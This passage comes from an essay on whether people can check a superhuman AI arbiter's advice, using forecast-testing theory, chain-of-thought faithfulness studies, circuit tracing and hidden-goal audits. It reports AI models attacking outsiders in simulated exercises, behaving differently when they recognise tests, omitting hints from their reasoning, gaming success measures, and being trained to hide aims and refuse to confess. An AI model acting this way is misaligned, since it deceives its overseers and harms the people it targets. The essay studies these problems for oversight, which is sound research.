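A record also describes one version of a system, and may not carry over to the next. Goldman suggests that novices can infer that people trained by proven experts probably have comparable skills. The evidence on whether a similar inference works when developers replace one AI model with the next is discouraging. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put eight recent models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each one tried to plant malicious code with outsiders who had nothing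 to do with the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did so, but its successor GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

A car crash is visible at once, and people rarely disagree about whether it happened. But under the twenty-five-year rule, no statute would lapse for a generation, and several more generations might pass before anyone could tell whether minorities had lost protections they would otherwise have kept.

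Goldman's eclipse has the same drawback. His prediction becomes easy to check in 2130, which doesn't help someone who had to decide in 2000 whether to believe it. Success with short-range forecasts doesn't solve this problem, since a forecaster may be excellent at a range of one year and useless at a hundred. Similarly, a thousand bridges that have stood for five years are weak evidence that any of them will stand for a century, because the faults that matter may take decades to show. And no outcome will ever settle some of the assembly's questions, such as how much the insecurity of minorities should count, because they are partly questions of value.

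Even when people can see what happened, they also need to know what would have happened otherwise. Goldman's repair example includes this comparison, since the novice sees the machine start working again sooner than machines that nobody worked on. Cars allow an unusually good comparison. The IIHS study compared Waymo's 50 million miles with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places and years.

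A country has only one history, so the assembly's successors can't compare it with one in which the assembly chose a different rule. They could look at other countries, but there are fewer than two hundred, and they differ in wealth, size, and nearly everything else that affects how a constitution works.

It is also unclear which alternative the system has to outperform. The average for human drivers includes drunk and sleepy ones, so a self-driving car can be safer than average and still less safe than a careful driver. The most obvious alternative for the assembly is the rule its members would have chosen without help, but they could also entrench nothing, or adopt the system's rule for one twenty-five-year term and then review it. Even if the system were better than people at choosing permanent rules, adopting its choice might do more harm than making no permanent rule.

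### An arbiter that affects its own score

An eclipse is a clean test of an astronomer's predictions because no astronomer can move the moon. But Rost argues that a powerful arbiter's decisions would change the world in which people are trying to judge it, which makes it very hard to say what would have happened without them. A system far more capable than its overseers could also foresee how they would measure its success and shape those measures.

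Suppose the assembly judges the rule by how many statutes the legislature improves at each renewal, and the system also helps legislators draft the renewals. The system could have them make a small, harmless amendment to every statute. The rule would then score very well, although the laws would be no better. This could happen without the system falsifying anything or even intending to deceive, simply because it pursued the target the assembly had set.

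Rost thinks that trying to choose better measures leads to a regress. To judge the arbiter, people need a measure of success. To know whether the measure is good, they have to understand how it relates to what they care about, and the arbiter may understand that relationship better than anyone else. They would then need the same ability they lacked when they turned to the arbiter.

Rost doesn't claim that this happens whenever an institution has power. Central banks change the economies in which people judge them, yet economists can still assess their performance. The problem grows as the gap in ability widens between an institution and the people judging it.

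Some outcomes are also hard for an arbiter to disguise, such as a famine, which people can recognize without a sophisticated index. The regress therefore seems weakest for gross failures and strongest for the kind of judgment the assembly needs, which is whether one workable rule is somewhat better than another over two centuries.

The assembly could avoid much of the problem by testing the system before giving it any power. It could keep the system's forecasts sealed from legislators and let outsiders choose the questions and score the answers. The scores would be more trustworthy because the system couldn't make its own predictions come true. But they would only show how well the system forecasts without influence, and the assembly wants to know how it performs when its recommendations have permanent effects.

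### When the system can tell that it is being tested

In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them. The cars' good laboratory results hid their high emissions on the road. AI models may do something similar without being programmed to, because some can recognize when they are being tested.

Researchers already had evidence in 2025 that AI models could often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of test material and records of real use, drawn from 61 datasets, and asked them to say which was which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that if it were shown one test and one real case, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83%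 of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

A model's ability to recognize tests can make its record of good conduct harder to interpret, as AISI's October 2026 study shows. The study followed an incident in July, when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of AISI's own tests and, in its reasoning, treated the people it was targeting as simulated. According to AISI (2026), nobody came to harm. In the later simulations, only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning that its conduct might be under test. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often and recognized such tests far more often.

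Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic may have trained the later models to behave better, or those models may have become better at noticing when someone was checking. Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict different behavior outside the test.

A test can also make a system look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nothing was real, its score would overstate the danger. The researchers still treat attacks in a simulation as important evidence, partly because the July incident showed that a model can mistake real people for simulated ones. But their evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises and depends heavily on the models' written reasoning, which nobody can fully verify.

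More tests would help expose a system that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99% of tests, its chance of passing 1,000 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But a more cautious system might behave well unless it was sure that nobody was testing it. It would then pass every test, just as a trustworthy system would. Since a clean record would be equally likely from either system, by Bayes' rule it couldn't change the odds between them, no matter how long it was.

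Much of the assembly's evidence would be the system's answers to questions, and the AISI study gives a reason to assess those separately from its conduct. The researchers replayed the July incident with more and more evidence in Mythos 5's notes that its target was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of this evidence, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it resumed the task without first being asked about this, it attacked in every run. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers also added a section telling it not to. A record of only its answers to this question would have looked good, because it would have left out the attacks.

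Some good conduct also reflects a lack of opportunity. GPT-5.5 never got as far as delivering malicious code, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models like this might attack more often where attacking is easier. An AI system that has only advised people who were free to ignore it has built its record under similar restraints. The assembly would remove the most important restraint, because no later legislature could repeal the rule the system recommended.

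## Whether a test of forecasts can tell knowledge from bluff

Many of the forecasts the assembly could collect before its vote will be probabilities. For example, the system might give a 70% chance that the legislature will pass its next budget on time. A late budget wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because a 70% chance of passing on time implies a 30% chance of delay. The members can judge such forecasts only over many cases, and they need a rule for doing so.

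Economists and statisticians have worked out what rules for judging forecasts can achieve when the forecaster may be bluffing. In their standard problem, a forecaster announces each day's chance of rain, and a tester who knows no meteorology compares his forecasts with the weather. She wants to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities and fail anyone who knows nothing.

### Calibration

The most popular rule is to check whether the forecaster is *calibrated*. This means that it rains on about 70% of the days for which he announced 70%, on about 20% of the days for which he announced 20%, and so on. Suppose he says 80% on 50 days and 20% on another 50. If it rains on 40 of the 80% days and 10 of the 20% days, he is perfectly calibrated. If it rains on only 30 of the 80% days, he gave an 80% chance to something that happened 60% of the time. To get his calibration score, the tester squares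 the gap for each forecast and weights it by the share of days on which he used that forecast:

0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02

A perfect score is 0.

This check works well on honest but overconfident people. As Foster and Vohra recount in *Calibration* (2011), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared pundits' ten-year forecasts with what happened. Optimists assigned a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened only 15% of the time. Pessimists assigned a 70% probability to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

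But a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart recommend using the *Brier score* instead, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecaster who is always right scores 0, and the one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who said 90% on the rainy days and 10% on the dry days would score 0.01, far better than 0.25, even though he is slightly less well calibrated.

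The Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and a *refinement* score, which measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. The Brier score is good for comparing forecasters, but it doesn't give the tester a pass mark. If rain were as random as a coin toss, someone who knew the true probabilities would score 0.25, the same as someone who knew nothing and always said 50%. To tell ignorance from unpredictable weather, the tester would have to know in advance how predictable the weather was.

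### Passing without knowledge

If the tester only checks whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days, a bluffer can pass with a simple method that Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) give in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*. He announces 100% if his past forecasts add up to less than the number of rainy days so far, 0% if they add up to more, and 50% if they are equal. After the first day, this means predicting with certainty that today will be like yesterday. The sum of his forecasts never differs from the number of rainy days by more than a half, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual share of rainy days.

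A full calibration check would usually catch the forecaster, because it would stay dry on many of the days for which he announced 100%. But no fixed forecasting method is guaranteed to pass this check. If it rained whenever his forecast was below 50% and stayed dry whenever his forecast was 50% or more, every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can avoid this danger by randomizing. Their forecaster looks only at past forecasts and past weather, and chooses each day's forecast partly by chance. He is almost certain to end up calibrated whatever the weather does, even if it reacts to his earlier forecasts, because it can't react to a random choice he hasn't made yet.

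### Why a stricter test doesn't help

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that tests harder than calibration have the same weakness under fairly mild conditions. The tester has to reach a verdict after a set number of days, using only the forecasts and the weather. To be fair to real experts, she must also give a forecaster who announces the true probabilities a high chance of passing, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are. A bluffer who knows her test and may randomize then has a method that gives him a 95% chance of passing too, on every possible sequence of weather.

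The result is easiest to see in a one-day test. The bluffer says the chance of rain is 50%. If the tester failed him whenever it rained, she would also fail a real expert half the time when the chance really was 50%. The same is true if she failed him whenever it stayed dry, so she has to pass him either way.

In a longer test, a bluffer can't be sure of passing by saying 50% every day. Ten days, each wet or dry, can go 1,024 ways, and the tester can fail someone who always says 50% on up to 5% of them, such as ten wet days in a row. The bluffer needs a method that works even on those sequences.

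Sandroni proved that the bluffer has a strategy for passing by treating the test as a game between him and an imaginary opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather. The bluffer wins if he passes. If Nature had to announce first the probability with which it would choose each sequence of weather, the bluffer would know the true probabilities. He could give them as his forecasts and pass 95% of the time, because the test has to pass true forecasts that often.

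In reality, Nature doesn't announce its strategy. But the minimax theorem of game theory implies that moving second gives no advantage in a game like this if both players can randomize. So if the bluffer can secure a 95% chance of winning against every strategy Nature might announce, he also has a single random strategy that secures it without an announcement, and he can work out that strategy from the test alone.

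This is possible because the tester promises to pass every real expert, whatever the truth turns out to be. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to testers with no deadline. Even if the tester can wait as long as she likes before failing someone, the bluffer still passes with almost the same probability, provided she uses only the forecasts he actually made. Penalties don't help either. If she pays for forecasts and punishes anyone who fails, terms good enough to attract an informed forecaster whatever the truth is will also attract an ignorant one who judges the offer by its worst case.

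If developers train a system to be calibrated, it may learn to match its probabilities to how often events happen without learning much about the subject, even if it doesn't intend to bluff.

### What it takes to catch a bluffer

Each way around the theorem gives up one of its conditions. For example, the tester could keep her test secret, since a bluffer needs to know the test, or at least the odds that she will choose each possible test. Olszewski and Sandroni's *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008) includes a two-day example in which real experts are guaranteed only a 3/8 chance of passing. A bluffer who anticipates the tester's choice can also get very close to 3/8, but a tester who anticipates the bluffer can hold him to 2/8. The advantage goes to whoever is better at predicting the other, which is a problem for people testing a system more capable than they are.

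She could also ask for a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible future. In 2006, Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed that there are tests of this kind that no bluffer can be sure of passing. But these tests may take too long to expose a bluffer. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that he can pick any number of days, even a million, and be nearly certain not to fail within that time.

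A tester who already knows something about the subject is better able to catch bluffers. If she knows that one of two very different theories must be true, a bluffer has to guess between them, and he can't be sure of much more than an even chance of passing. Olszewski and Sandroni found that she can also catch bluffers if she rules out theories that too often put the chance of rain near 50%. This helps explain why the theorem doesn't undermine trust in Goldman's astronomer, who predicted eclipses with near certainty. A bluffer can pass the tests in the theorem because those tests must also accept experts on subjects that nobody could predict so sharply.

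In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) prove that a bluffer can't reliably pass a test that allows only theories a forecaster could learn from data and then use to predict frequencies far into the future. The test requires the forecaster to name a date by which he will have learned enough. Stewart gets a similar result for a tester who has prior beliefs about which theories are likely and accepts a risk of failing a real expert that is small according to those beliefs.

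But the tester may then fail someone who is right. An honest expert on the effects of constitutions would probably put many probabilities near 50%, so a rule against such forecasts might exclude the adviser the assembly wants. The members would also be ruling out, before the test began, any insight that no human theory allows for, though they are consulting the system because it may have such insights.

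The proof also sets no limit on how much computing the bluffer can do. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) uses this in a test that reads the data, a string of zeros and ones, as a large number followed by its prime factors. The test fails any forecaster who gave the correct factors a very low probability if those factors then appear. An expert who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because very improbable events rarely happen. But a bluffer who could pass on every possible sequence could also factor any number, and much of today's encryption depends on factoring being too hard.

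Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting methods. This seems right for the theorem in its full generality, though a bluffer can fake plain calibration on an ordinary computer. Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test also catches a bluffer only if the data contain factoring puzzles, and it isn't clear how questions about budgets and statutes would contain them. They show that testers can always devise a test that defeats forecasters with less computing power than the test uses. The assembly, however, is more likely to have less computing power than the arbiter it is testing. In their later survey, Foster and Vohra say that people should be skeptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

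### Comparing two forecasters

Tests become much more powerful when a second forecaster knows the truth. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) multiply the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened, and pick the forecaster with the higher product. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on some days and 10% on others, in no pattern that an outsider could see. One forecaster knows which kind of day it is, and the other always says 50%. If the more likely weather comes on 18 of 20 days, the informed forecaster's product is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², which is about 1,570 times the other's product of 0.5²⁰.

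Nobody could have caught the bluffer without the informed forecaster, because to an outsider this weather looks just like a series of coin tosses. The bluffer's method in Sandroni's theorem protects him whatever the weather does, but not against a rival who knows more about each day than he does.

In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) test two forecasters on the days when they disagree in a particular way, such as when one gives a 40% chance of rain and the other 30%. It can't rain on both 40% and 30% of those days, so if there are enough of them, at least one forecaster must turn out to be wrong. They prove that a real expert always passes this test in the long run, whatever the others do, and that a bluffer facing a real expert fails for almost every (in a technical sense) way the weather could truly work.

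Someone who hears a rival's forecast first can look up how often it rained when the rival gave the same forecast before, and announce that frequency. Foster and Hart show that in the long run his Brier score will be at least as good as the rival's, even if he knows nothing about the weather. The assembly would therefore have to collect sealed forecasts.

A more serious problem is finding the informed rival. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's method always picks a winner, even if both forecasters are bluffing. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version that at most one bluffer can be expected to pass, but it sometimes fails a real expert, and it doesn't work if the bluffers coordinate their random choices. The assembly has no human expert to match the system, and other AI systems share many of its errors. When two systems make the same mistake they don't disagree, so a comparison between them reveals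 nothing. (Debate between AI systems is also a contest between two sources, but with arguments in place of forecasts.)

### Following advisers without knowing who is the expert

People may not need to identify the expert to make good decisions, because even a bluffer's calibrated forecasts are safe to use in one respect. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that people who always take the action that looks best under a calibrated forecast will have no regret in the long run, meaning they couldn't have done better by consistently taking some other action whenever that forecast came up. This benefit is modest, since a forecast of 50% every day can be calibrated without helping anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

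A stronger guarantee comes from a branch of computer science called prediction with expert advice. Suppose there are N advisers and T rounds. In each round the advisers make forecasts, the follower combines them into one forecast, and then everyone sees the outcome. Each forecast has a loss between 0 and 1, such as its squared error. The follower knows nothing about the subject and wants a total loss over the T rounds that is little more than the best adviser's.

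She gives every adviser a starting weight of 1 and uses the weighted average of their forecasts. After each round, she multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number that sets how quickly she reacts to mistakes. With η = 0.0745, an adviser whose losses total 30 has about 4.4 times the weight of one whose losses total 50. If they are the only two advisers, the better one has 82% of the total weight.

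The follower can lose heavily only when the advisers she trusts most lose heavily, and then the total weight drops sharply. If F is her total loss, the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least ηF − η²T/8 over T rounds. But the total weight starts at N and can't fall below the weight of the best adviser, which is e^(−ηB) if that adviser's total loss is B. The logarithm therefore can't fall by more than ηB + ln N. Putting the two together gives

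F ≤ B + (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The last two terms are smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and then

F ≤ B + √((T/2) ln N)

For two advisers and 1,000 rounds, the square root is √(500 × 0.693), or about 19. The follower therefore loses at most about 19 more than the better adviser, or less than 0.02 more per round. With 1,000 advisers, she would lose at most about 59 more than the best of them. Unlike the 3/n rule, this bound doesn't require the rounds to be independent, and it holds even if the advisers know her method and try to mislead her.

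The assembly could use the system as one adviser and its own members' judgment as the other. It would then be certain of doing almost as well as whichever turned out to be better, without having to decide in advance which that was or understand any of the system's reasons. People may already do something like this informally. Douven and Kriegeskorte, in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, used a large set of real human probability judgments to simulate communities whose members gradually gave more weight to peers who had outperformed them. The members learned whom to defer to, and they learned faster when they shared reputations. (In Huang's simulation, following the best-rated colleagues too early made the community less accurate.)

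The guarantee is only relative, however. If the better adviser loses 400 over 1,000 rounds, the follower may lose 419.

### Unscored questions and one-off choices

The weighting method needs a score for every adviser in every round. A single outcome is enough to score all the forecasts, but after a decision people see only the results of the option they chose. If the legislature rejects the tax the system recommends, nobody will find out how that tax would have worked. Some versions of the method handle this, but they have weaker guarantees and require the follower to choose at random some of the time, which few legislatures would accept.

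*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. One of them is better informed, and both care only about looking better to the public. The paper considers tests that score each round and average the scores. Some test of this kind identifies the better-informed side in the long run if both sides commit themselves at the same time, but in general none does if one side can respond to the other's choice. An AI adviser could respond in this way if it saw the legislature's draft before commenting on it.

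Even when such a test exists, it gives the government a reason to decide badly. Babichenko proves that when there are two options, no such test can both identify the better-informed side and ensure more than half the benefit of the best decisions. The government could already achieve half by choosing at random.

The guarantee does not cover questions that are scored too late or never, because the system's weight would come entirely from its answers to other questions.

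The guarantee is also useless for a single choice. With two advisers, one round and a maximum loss of 1, it limits the expected loss to √(0.5 × 0.693), or about 0.59, above the better adviser's. Tossing a coin to decide which adviser to follow lowers that limit to 0.5.

Suppose the assembly follows the method for 999 ordinary decisions, and the system does so much better than the members that it ends up with nearly all the weight. If the thousandth decision is the permanent rule, the assembly will follow the system's advice, and a disastrous rule will count as a loss of 1, the same as a badly wrong budget forecast. Foster and Vohra describe a similar problem with fund managers, who can use derivatives to produce good returns for long periods while hiding a risk of very large losses. The members could rescale the losses so that only a ruined constitution counted as 1. But a guarantee of losing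 at most 19 more than the better adviser would then allow for 19 ruined constitutions, so it wouldn't protect the only one they have.

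## What can be learned by inspecting the arbiter's reasoning

Good scores on a thousand ordinary questions are weak evidence that the system is right about one permanent choice. Inspecting its reasoning looks more promising, because that reasoning concerns the decision the assembly has to make. Nobody has followed the full reasoning behind the twenty-five-year rule, but people can learn something about an argument without following it, just as a clerk can search a thousand-page contract for a company's name without understanding the contract.

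Inspectors might learn which factors influenced the decision, what the arbiter was aiming for, or whether its reasoning was good. Reasoning is good if it accounts for what matters, relies on correct facts, and gives each consideration the right weight.

Even if inspectors could prove which considerations the system had weighed, and that it sincerely wanted the best rule for the country, it might still have forecast the legislature's workload wrongly or given too little weight to the insecurity of minorities. Similarly, an untrained person designing a bridge may consider the load, the wind and the cost, and sincerely want the bridge to stand, but still design one that falls down.

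### Testing written reasoning with planted hints

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and they call it *faithful* if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. A faithful chain of thought can still be a bad argument, because a model might pick an answer for a foolish reason and write that reason down.

Because a model's real reasoning is hard to read, researchers test whether its written chain of thought is faithful by adding an influence they know about. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the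 model mentions the hint.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). The unfaithful texts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long and thorough explanation was not a sign of a faithful one. When further training taught models to exploit such hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

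Young repeated the test with 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones. The rate varied widely with the type of hint. Models mentioned the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a statement that the model itself had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation.

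A rough keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. The assembly should therefore ask for the system's original reasoning as well as the readable summaries, even though nobody can follow the original.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues reported 39%, Chua and Evans (2025) reported 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Young reported 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made models more likely to mention them. Scoring also affects the results. For the hints about a professor's opinion, Young's two scoring methods gave faithfulness rates of 97.3% and 53.9% on the same texts. The first method accepted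 certain key phrases as sufficient, while the second used an AI judge to assess whether the model's argument depended on the hint. A response that mentions the professor but relies on a separate, made-up argument could pass the first and fail the second.

In one study, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, against 7% for an earlier DeepSeek model that wasn't trained to produce long chains of thought. But models can be unfaithful even when nobody plants a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases in which a model gives the same answer to two contradictory yes-or-no questions and justifies it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests, but they still weren't entirely faithful.

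People may see more of a model's reasoning when a task is harder. A model can copy an answer from a hint without mentioning the hint, but if using the hint takes several steps of calculation, the model will usually write those steps down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) confirmed this effect in eleven models. This should help people check an arbiter, because its decisions would take a lot of working out. However, the experiments used only simple hints, and the result holds only as long as models don't hide their calculations in text that looks like something else.

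The assembly could adapt the planted-hint test without learning any constitutional theory. It could ask the system the same hundred questions about constitutions twice, the second time adding a note that one option would earn the developer a great deal of money. If the recommendations moved toward that option and the reasoning never mentioned the note, the members would know that the reasoning left out something important. If the recommendations didn't move, that would be some evidence of impartiality, unless the system had recognized the test. The test can only detect influences that somebody thinks to plant.

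The members would probably have to commission these tests themselves. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI published some results but measured faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind did not cover it systematically in its safety reports.

### Tracing a sum through the model

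Researchers can also look for the factors behind an answer in the model's internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. One of its examples is how the model adds 36 and 59.

Researchers could learn little by studying Claude's neurons, the simple units that do much of its computing, because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. So they trained a *replacement model*, which imitates the neurons using a much larger set of 30 million units called *features*. Each feature is active on only a few kinds of text, and people can often label it by looking at examples of those texts. One feature, for instance, is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

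The researchers then gave the model the sum and recorded which features became active and how strongly each one affected the others. They drew the result as a network called an *attribution graph*, then removed the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the full method.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One roughly estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Claude then combines the two results and answers 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

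When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method in school, but the graph showed a different one. The researchers traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that Claude learned to describe addition from texts people had written, and learned to do addition separately, during training that rewarded correct predictions. Claude's account was false, but there is no sign that it was trying to deceive anyone. The answer was also correct, so an unfaithful explanation doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad.

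An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, researchers change the features inside Claude and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding 6 and 9 unexpectedly active while Claude was filling in the publication year of volume 36 of a scientific journal. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

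Circuit tracing can find influences that nobody planted. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. Claude claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward from the hint, choosing steps that would lead to the suggested answer.

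Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it revealed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. At three hours for every fifty words, a 100,000-word argument would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. These figures date from March 2025, and AI systems could now do some of the work, but the assembly would then have to trust those systems too.

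### Searching for a hidden aim

A list of the factors a system considers doesn't reveal what it is trying to achieve. A system trying to keep a legislature dependent on AI and one trying to produce good laws would both consider how long renewals take. Researchers test how well people can detect a hidden aim by training a model to have one, then asking auditors who don't know what it is to look for it.

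In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal.

Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't look for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor. They built 56 models for it to investigate, planted one of 14 behaviors in each, and trained them all not to confess. Some slightly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else.

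The auditor, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. This tool used another AI model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the audited model then continued. The continuations often revealed what the audited model had learned.

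Tools that examined the models' internal activity did less well overall, although they sometimes helped a lot. In one set of models skeptical of AI regulation, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which features were active. But two of the text-only tools found it in 15 of 16. Another internal tool was meant to make the models more honest by adjusting their activity directly. It reduced the auditor's success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models began admitting to faults they didn't have.

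The training method also affected how hard a model was to audit. The hardest models had learned their behavior from example conversations, and their training had penalized confessions directly. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time, averaged across all the tools.

Suppose the assembly's members think there is a 20% chance that the system has a hidden aim. If auditors find 58% of hidden aims and never report one that isn't there, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 9.5%. If they find only 22%, the chance falls to about 16%. Every model in AuditBench had something hidden, so we can't use its results to estimate how often auditors would report a hidden aim in a system that has none.

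A real hidden aim could be easier or harder to find. A better auditor than Haiku 4.5 might find more, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may leave clearer traces than ones that develop gradually during training. They also mention an exercise in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. The assembly's system would be far more capable than any of these models, and perhaps better at hiding its aims.

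Auditors might get help from the system itself. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a way to train models to report their own objectives. Claude's mistaken account of how it does addition is a reason to be careful with such reports, but models may report their goals more accurately than their methods. Before they were trained not to confess, the AuditBench models often disclosed their hidden behaviors when asked.

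### From good aims to good judgment

Inspection can establish more about an arbiter's motives than about its judgment. People can recognize a bad motive in an arbiter that judges better than they do, just as a novice can spot an expert's conflict of interest. For example, any member of the assembly can understand an auditor's finding that the system favors its developer. An auditor might also find how much weight the system gives to the insecurity of minorities, but somebody would still have to decide whether that weight is right.

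Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude's reasoning as it chose a question to ask about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and severe abdominal pain. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the word wasn't in the prompt, and Claude suggested asking about problems with her vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about her appetite instead, which fits another possible diagnosis. A doctor can see that the original reasoning was sound because doctors already know how to diagnose preeclampsia.

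Another case involved a man with swollen ankles who was tired and short of breath. Claude suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers considered this an excellent question because chest pain helps distinguish between two possible heart conditions. They could see many of the factors behind the suggestion in the graph, and they had no reason to suspect a bad motive, but they couldn't tell whether Claude had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis or had just picked a common symptom. They also noticed that Claude used many rules of thumb at once, some medically sounder than others.

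A doctor could sort those rules into good and bad ones, but nobody could do the same for the parts of an arbiter's reasoning about constitutions that go beyond what experts know.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People could perhaps learn from the arbiter how to judge reasoning that exceeds their understanding. The best evidence for this comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas that human players don't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

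AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it chose in a given position with ones it rejected. They searched for a simple pattern of internal activity that was consistently stronger in the chosen continuation, or consistently weaker if the plan was to prevent something. Each such pattern was a candidate chess concept.

They then checked whether they could teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A further check eliminated 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games could account for them too well. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both. (Some of the others were probably familiar ideas, or applied to only one position, so these figures don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people.)

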